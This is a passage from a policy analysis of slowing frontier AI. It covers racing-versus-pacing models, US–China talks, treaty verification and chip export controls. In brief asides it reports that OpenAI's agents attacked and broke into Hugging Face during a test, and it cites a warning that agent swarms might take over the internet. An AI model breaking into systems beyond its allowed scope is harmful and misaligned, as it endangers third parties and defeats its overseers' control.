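| 11% | 4.8 | Racing or pacing | 6 months |
| 12% | 4.5 | Racing or pacing | 13 months |
| 15% | 4.0 | Racing or pacing | 38 months |
| 25% | 2.9 | Pacing | Any |

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If *g* rose to 0.75, pacing would become possible at a risk of 5 per cent instead of 10.

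### Why secrecy makes cheating pay

The last column of the table shows the case where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, such as the months between an AI system's first internal use and its release. A firm that secretly raced during the delay would build a lead before its rival could respond, and in the model the rival never catches up.

At a risk of 12 per cent and a lag of six months, cheating is worth about 4.8 years of profit, slightly less than the 5.0 from pacing. With an 18-month lag, a firm that cheats gains nine months of full-speed progress before anyone notices, and cheating is worth 5.2 years. Both firms would therefore benefit from letting outsiders report on their unreleased models, which is the economic case for Amodei's embedded evaluators.

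The result also counts against one proposal for slowing down without China, which is to hold back new models for six months. The delay might keep American methods from Chinese laboratories, but it would lengthen the time a laboratory could race unseen. The two policies are compatible only if evaluators report which models the companies have before the companies release them.

The model leaves out the danger from unreleased AI systems, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Including that danger would make secret racing less attractive, but it would also mean that a disaster could come before anyone detected the cheating. The model also leaves out disagreement between the firms about the risk. If one firm put it at 5 per cent and the other at 15, the more optimistic firm would race and the agreement would collapse.

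Pacing in the model also requires the leader to give up its lead. The leading firm advances no faster than safety until its rival catches up, and then both continue together. In one example, a leader that slowed for a rival that never stopped racing lost about 1.5 per cent of the value of its business. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but few American politicians would accept a deal that let China catch up.

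### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei applauded the hotline. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters.

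Neither step limits what either country can build, but a hotline could prevent an accidental war. If runaway American agents broke into Chinese government servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government unless someone explained it quickly.

Some Chinese commentators, including the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, see the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Chinese officials have asked more for wider access to AI than for slower development of the most advanced systems. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against a few countries and companies monopolising the technology.

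Amodei's plan gives Beijing reasons for suspicion. He wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and in November he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and equipment, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres and crack down on distillation. He argues that these measures give American companies room to be careful. To Beijing, the plan could look like a request to stop while it is behind and stay behind. By contrast, the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model accepts pacing partly because it has already caught up.

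### Draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Even the largest unmonitored cluster would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit.

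The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. It acknowledges that its terms would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It justifies these drawbacks on the grounds that the race is more dangerous. Anyone who thinks the danger is much lower has no reason to accept them.

Amodei does not want a full stop. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone or would oppose a pause even if a treaty bound China.

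Supporters of a treaty also disagree about whether it should come before domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project's plan *AI 2040* put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Domestic rules would train inspectors and produce testing methods that a treaty could use later.

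### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are easy to find, and Epoch AI already estimates the power of individual American sites from satellite images and public records. Governments can also count chips because only a few companies make the best ones, but smuggled and older chips are harder to trace.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A run of 10^25 operations would take about a month on 10,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed. Those chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly 14 MW, less than many ordinary data centres. From outside, the building and its electricity bill would look the same whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

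*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistle-blower protection programmes. Many of the technologies do not exist yet, and nobody has tested any of them against a government determined to cheat. Whistle-blowers need no new technology, but Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet germ-weapons programme only after about 14 years.

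Better algorithms are the hardest advances to detect. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in two years a training run at MIRI's limit would match one that uses nine times as much computing power today. A fixed limit would therefore gradually permit what it was meant to prevent. Lowering the limit every year would require knowing how fast secret research was advancing, and banning the research would require inspectors to monitor people's ideas.

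Small training runs are another gap, because a laboratory could distil or fine-tune an existing model on far fewer chips than it took to train the original. Copies of already published models will also stay in circulation. So an agreement could slow the most expensive part of frontier work fairly reliably, but not the spread of abilities that already exist.

### Agreements backed by sabotage

Governments might threaten to punish a country that cheats directly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by being ready to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite this idea and the AI Futures Project's plan as ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

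If a country discovers that its rival has cheated for a year, resuming the race would leave the rival's lead in place and add to the danger, whereas sabotage that wrecked the rival's computers could remove the lead. The threat of sabotage might also deter a country that was far ahead and did not fear a race.

But each government would still have to detect the cheating, and could miss the same things an inspector would. A mistaken attack would be an act of aggression against a nuclear power. An attack would fail if copies of the model survived elsewhere. A government that expected an attack would also have a strong reason to hide its chips, which would make inspections harder.

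### What critics doubt

Critics have good reason to expect distrust to defeat an agreement. Inspectors who could tell what a laboratory was training might also learn its methods. Anthropic and OpenAI already limit what American evaluators see, and they would resist Chinese inspectors far more. Altman and Brockman themselves write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

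Commercial pressure makes a domestic agreement harder to reach. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". A company that expects to pull ahead has the most to lose by stopping, and its consent may matter most.

Third countries are a smaller problem for now. Together, countries other than the United States and China have about a quarter as much AI compute as the United States. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, they would be about six and a half months behind the United States even if they pooled every chip. They are unlikely to do that, and American companies control some of those chips. Third countries therefore pose little threat to a joint pause of a few months, but a pause of several years would have to include more of them.

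A treaty could take years to come into force. The Biological Weapons Convention took nearly three years after countries began signing it, even though it had no inspectors. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. If he is right, a treaty would come too late to address the danger that worries him most, though the United States and China could agree on a temporary limit sooner.

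### Whether the backlash helps or hurts

Domestic opposition makes an American promise to slow down more credible. Beijing may suspect that a president who announces a pause is hiding a secret project, but it can see voters and state governments blocking data centres. Public hostility to AI would also make it easier for a president to get a treaty through the Senate.

The same opposition weakens the threat that would hold an agreement together, which is that each side will race if the other cheats. In the example above, with a risk of 12 per cent, a firm whose rival would respond to cheating by racing gets 4.5 years of profit by racing and 5.0 by pacing. If the rival would pace whatever happened, the firm would get 8.3 years by racing. China would be in that position if it believed that American voters would never let the industry speed up again. It could then wait without conceding anything,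 as the Soviet Union received Nixon's concession without accepting inspections.

The backlash does less damage to a future agreement if a large share, *d*, of Chinese progress depends on following the United States, because China would then slow down too while it waited.

A waiting period or a limit on training would work as a bargaining offer, because officials could lift either within days if China refused to match it. A freeze on construction would be a poor offer, because a large site takes about two years to build and the United States could not quickly make up the lost time.

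As they stand, the American measures are more likely to make an agreement harder to reach than easier. None of the conditions for ending the Sanders moratorium depends on what China does. Its ban on AI hardware exports gives other governments some reason to pass similar laws, but it gives China less, because the United States already denies China its best chips. Congress could add a clause ending the freeze if China did not adopt a similar limit by a fixed date. Many of the freeze's supporters would probably oppose that, because a Chinese limit would not solve local problems such as noise from data centres.

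## Slowing AI by controlling chips

Unlike a treaty to slow AI, controls on chips don't need China's consent. The United States and its allies make nearly all the advanced chips used to build frontier AI. Washington could slow development at home and refuse to supply its rivals, which would slow them too. If this worked, the United States could take more care without losing its lead.

The earlier model of the American lead shows how strong such controls would have to be. In that model, the United States slows to a fraction *r* of its normal speed, and a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on following it. Suppose new controls also cut the rest of Chinese progress to a fraction *c* of its normal speed. The lead then shrinks by (1 − *d*)(*c* − *r*) months each month. If *d* is zero and the United States moves at half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months without new controls and 28 months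 if they cut Chinese progress by a quarter. If they cut Chinese progress by half, the lead stops shrinking. Here *c* covers only new controls, because today's lead already reflects the existing ones. Relaxing the existing controls would push *c* above 1.

### Why chips are a control point

Ideas and model files cross borders easily, and researchers can change countries, but chips are physical goods that frontier developers need in huge numbers. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. Elon Musk's xAI had 230,000 advanced chips in its Colossus fleet by June 2025.

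Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia's designs provide as much as two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the vast majority of American-designed AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that the chips need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

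These machines are hard to copy. ASML sold its first commercial immersion machines, an older type, in 2003, but TSMC did not use improved versions to make 7-nanometre chips until 2018. SMIC, China's main chipmaker, is stuck at 7 nanometres, three generations behind TSMC.

The United States does not control this supply alone. American law can reach TSMC because its factories use American equipment, but keeping ASML's best machines out of China requires the cooperation of the Dutch government, which has helped since 2019. A policy that angered the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could weaken the controls it relies on.

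### National shares of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share, including chips China makes itself, at about 10 per cent. Epoch AI based the figures on customs records, which show where chips go but not who uses them, so when a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia, the chips count towards Malaysia's share.

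Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to limit training could therefore reach most of the supply through five American companies.

### Projections for 2026

In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected how much computing power each country would acquire in 2026 under different policies.

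The calculation starts from production. American companies would supply chips equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300s, and Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000. American buyers usually take three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China, or about 5.17 million, which is 31 times China's output. If smugglers diverted 4 per cent of American production, as the think tank estimates they did in 2024, China's total would rise to about 443,000 and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. (Alexander rounds it to ten in Astral Codex Ten.)

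| Policy on chips for China | Share of planned American chips reaching China | American advantage in compute acquired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0% | 31 to 1 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% | 11.2–11.7 to 1 |
| Limited B30A sales | 26% of Nvidia's | 3.3–4.0 to 1 |
| Larger B30A sales | 45% of Nvidia's | 1.7–2.4 to 1 |
| Sales by all American chipmakers | up to 45% of the industry's | 1.6 to 1, or China ahead by 1.1 to 1 |

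The less favourable figure in each range assumes that factories can't expand, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for other buyers.

The first two rows support the idea that controls could offset the effects of a slowdown. If the United States ended chip smuggling, its companies could give up about 60 per cent of their new chips and still acquire nearly 12 times as much computing power as China. But the projections leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the real advantage is smaller.

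### H200 sales, smuggling and renting

Trump turned down the Blackwell sale in November 2025. A month later he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip from the previous generation, which 18 of the 20 largest publicly documented AI clusters still mainly used. According to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could then offer China. With H200s, Chinese laboratories could match an American training cluster by spending about 50 per cent more. The think tank estimated that unlimited sales would cut the American advantage in 2026 compute from between 21:1 and 49:1 to between 1.2:1 and 6.7:1.

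So far, Beijing has done more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. In May it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but they could not complete the purchases without clearance from Beijing, according to Forkast. The Chinese government had told its AI companies to hold off to protect China's chip industry. After its results for the quarter to July, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, Live Trading News reports.

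Chinese companies found other chips for AI. According to 80,000 Hours, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that were made for gaming and design work and fall just below the export limits.

They also bought smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company, though the prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations Epoch counted. Megaspeed, which the United States blacklisted in November,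 had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Enforcement can reduce smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, although some of the trade may have moved to other routes.

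Renting became Chinese companies' largest source of access to restricted chips. American law restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Tencent rented from the American company Oracle and ByteDance used a cluster in Norway. Most rented capacity was in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to bring the finished model home.

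The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). From 31 May, regulators instead required Chinese-owned companies to have licences to buy chips for their foreign subsidiaries, Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* reports. The November rule then extended the controls to large-scale remote access. It is not yet known whether Chinese customers will find ways around it, perhaps by renting through companies whose ownership is hard to trace.

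### How much Huawei can make

Controls on American chips would matter less if Huawei could fill the gap, but it can't yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make far more chips than most analysts expect, and forecasts that it will produce 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's share falls in that forecast because its output grows more slowly than Nvidia's.

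Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen if the United States stopped adding compute, because Nvidia's American sales would then stop growing. At their projected 2026 output, Chinese chipmakers would need 31 years to make as much computing power as American buyers were due to acquire in 2026 alone, or five years if they doubled their output every year. A one-year freeze on American purchases would therefore not let China catch up with chips from its own factories, but a freeze lasting into the 2030s might.

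### The export clause in the moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate bill from Sanders, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House, would freeze construction at home and restrict hardware exports. From the day it became law, the commerce secretary would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without laws "comparable" to those that Congress must pass to end the freeze. The ban would cover hardware that the buyer meant to use in an AI data centre or to train or run AI models at scale. It would also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them, which matters because most American-designed chips come from Taiwan.

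Hardly any country could pass the test, because the laws it requires range from the approval of AI products to union jobs. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test the most powerful models, but it does not require government approval before every release or let communities veto data centres. The United States would also fail until Congress passed those laws.

The clause would therefore apply to Britain, Japan and most other allies as well as China, with no exemption for friendly countries and no provision for licences. Unlike the November export rule, it would not spare American companies' own projects abroad, so OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi and Google's in India could not receive new chips. The bill does not define "comparable", so a sympathetic commerce secretary might accept weaker foreign laws, while a strict one might accept none.

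The clause would do a lot to stop development from moving abroad. If American builders could not install new chips, Nvidia would look for buyers elsewhere, much as a carbon tax at home can make fuel cheaper abroad. Chips are scarce enough that it would soon find them. The clause would prevent a company blocked in Texas from shipping its chips to Johor, and it would prevent foreign competitors from buying them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to build AI that could eliminate jobs or destroy the planet.

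But several leaks would remain:

- Chips already abroad would keep working, and the clause does not restrict renting them. The November rule would still limit Chinese access.
- Huawei could sell to countries that Washington had cut off, though it has few chips to spare.
- Companies outside the United States could design AI chips of their own and use the manufacturing capacity that American designers no longer needed. How far American law could stop this would depend on other export rules.
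- A country that did pass comparable laws could import chips while construction in the United States remained frozen. American developers might then move there, although under the safeguards the sponsors want.

The clause would tighten controls on China only slightly, by ending H200 sales and by covering gaming cards that Chinese companies buy for AI. Its largest risk is that if Washington denied chips to its allies the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, their governments would have less reason to help it keep chipmaking machines and memory from China. Those controls limit China far more than the clause would.

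A narrower version of the bill would only require other countries to have comparable rules on frontier models, such as safety tests and limits on training. Allies could meet that condition fairly quickly, and it would address the risk of careless development more directly than a demand for union jobs. But many of the bill's supporters care about those jobs and might not accept the change.

### Caps on training compute

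A cap forbids any training run above a set number of operations. An inspector who knows the size of a cluster can calculate the largest run it could complete in a given time. The owners of large data centres could also report which customers had booked enough chips to exceed the cap.

Developers could try to avoid chip controls by splitting a training run across sites. Live Trading News points out that Microsoft already links sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train one model, and that the start-up Prime Intellect has trained a model across five countries. A rule that counted the total operations used to train a model would cover both cases. It would be harder to enforce if a developer used several cloud companies in different countries, none of which could see the whole run. Small sites have few other advantages, so a developer that chose them without explanation could attract inspectors.

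Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap over time, but chips would still matter. Anthropic argues in *2028* that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need compute. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI systems increased the supply of top-quality researchers a thousandfold, but progress sped up only 25-fold because the researchers did not have enough chips to test their ideas. This is a forecast, but it suggests that limits on compute would still slow development when AI does much of the research.

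A cap on single training runs would miss much of a laboratory's research. The Institute for Progress thinks frontier laboratories probably use most of their development compute for internal research, not for training the models they release. A company could obey the cap and still run thousands of smaller experiments. Limiting a laboratory's total research compute would slow both the experiments and the large training runs, but inspectors would then have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

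Laboratories could also get around the cap by distilling or fine-tuning an existing model, unless the cap included the operations used to train that model. Counting those operations would be impossible if the laboratory hid where its training data came from.

### Chips that are already installed

Governments can stop chip sales but can't easily take back chips already sold. If 660,000 smuggled H100s made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s. Fewer than 2 per cent of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. Export controls alone therefore cannot keep China below a training threshold of 10^26 operations, but they can limit how many such runs Chinese companies attempt, how much research those companies do and how far beyond the threshold they go.

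Chips already installed matter less as the industry grows. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales stopped today, the world's compute would be about 40 per cent of what it would otherwise have been after one year, and 16 per cent after two. A halt of a few months would make much less difference.

### Location checks

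Officials often learn that chips are missing only long after a sale. Location checks would verify where a chip is. In a common proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a coded reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent shows that the chip is at most about 200 kilometres from the server.

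Location checks would have helped in a case that 80,000 Hours describes, in which smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for a made-up brand. Changing the label would not change the chip's coded reply. CNAS (2026) recommends location checks along with tighter controls on memory.

The checks show where a chip is but not what it is doing, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese laboratory were renting it. A smuggler could disconnect a chip from the internet, but officials would then know to look for it. Smugglers might also tamper with the hardware, and chips sold before the rule might lack the secure components that the checks require.

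Inspectors therefore still need to visit data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export law, has about $50 million a year to spend on chips, Alexander writes. The AI Futures Project cites a CNAS proposal for another $57 million, including $12 million for a register of chips and random inspections. Together, those sums equal about 4% of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case.

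### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Critics of export controls argue that they help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Nvidia had 66 per cent of China's market for AI processors in 2024, but Bernstein expects that share to fall to roughly 8 per cent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei can reinvest the revenue it gains. It has bought more than $9 billion of tools for its own factories and set up a company to copy foreign tools, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports. If China eventually built a complete supply chain, Washington could no longer use export controls to slow Chinese AI.

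Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls began. China's government also restricts imports of American chips, most recently by delaying H200 purchases, so selling China more of them would not necessarily shrink Huawei's market. Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so imports would mostly add to Huawei's chips rather than replace them.

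Beijing's refusal can also support the critics' argument, because years of American restrictions may have convinced it that it can't rely on American suppliers. China would probably have developed its own chips anyway, but the controls may have made doing so more urgent. Nobody can tell the two effects apart using sales figures alone.

The critics' warning is strongest over the long term. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind in fast memory, with newer types due in 2027. But the Institute for Progress calculated that the United States and its partners would make 70 times as much of this memory as China in 2026. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed weak, and in the late 2030s if it became strict. If so, controls could protect a slowdown over the next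 few years, but they would be a poor basis for one meant to last decades.

### Whether controls spoil the chance of agreement

Chip controls also make it harder to ask Beijing for cooperation, because they add to its suspicion that a joint slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

Anthropic argues the opposite, that Washington has the best chance of productive talks on safety when its lead is large. The evidence for this is limited. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident hotline and an AI dialogue in September while the controls were in force, but this shows only that controls do not prevent modest steps. A treaty limiting AI development would require much more of China.

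The controls could also give Beijing a reason to negotiate if Washington offered to ease them in return for limits on AI training that inspectors could check. This would work only if American politicians were willing to ease the controls, and those who want the largest possible lead would probably object.

### Those who warn about China and want to sell it chips

Some people who warn strongly that regulation would hand the lead to China also support selling it chips. Jensen Huang has described China as "nanoseconds behind" the United States and has campaigned for Nvidia's right to sell there. David Sacks, who said that every month of the lead counts, worked to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was the White House's AI adviser.

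Supporters of selling chips to China have reasons beyond profit. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also learn its software, which might keep them tied to American technology. Sales would also deny Huawei revenue and make it less able to compete in other countries. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), the Trump administration argues that H200 exports would increase American chipmakers' market share while preserving the country's lead in hardware. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the rules keep each exported chip a generation behind when they should protect America's advantage in total compute. Others fear that too large a lead would alarm Beijing into making chip production its highest priority.

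The case for chip sales is stronger if superintelligence is far away. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites an argument by the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman that much of the policy depends on how far away it is. If AI is about to improve very rapidly, a lead in compute could be decisive. If progress levels off, American companies' share of the world market may matter more than a few months' advantage in models.

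Alexander finds inconsistencies in arguments about chips and safety rules. Some people claim that a chip shortage makes Chinese researchers more efficient, but they don't welcome strict safety rules as a way to make American researchers more efficient too. Someone who wants a small lead so as not to alarm China can't object to safety rules merely because they might shrink that lead.

His criticism is hard to answer if the lead is measured in months. Limited B30A sales would have cut the projected American advantage in new compute from 11.7:1 to 4:1. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would shorten the lead by about five months if the ratio lasted long enough to affect each country's total compute. The light safety rules that Alexander analysed would shorten it by about three days.

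Both sides of the debate over chip exports to China have financial interests in it. Nvidia would earn money from Chinese sales. The *New York Times* found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy, though he says ethics officials approved his position. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and needs chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to them.

Someone who cares mainly about the world market can consistently oppose safety rules and support chip sales, perhaps because both help American companies sell more. But that person has less reason to claim that pausing training for a few weeks would be a disaster. If each month of the lead is as valuable as Sacks has said, large chip sales would be much more dangerous than the safety rules he opposed.
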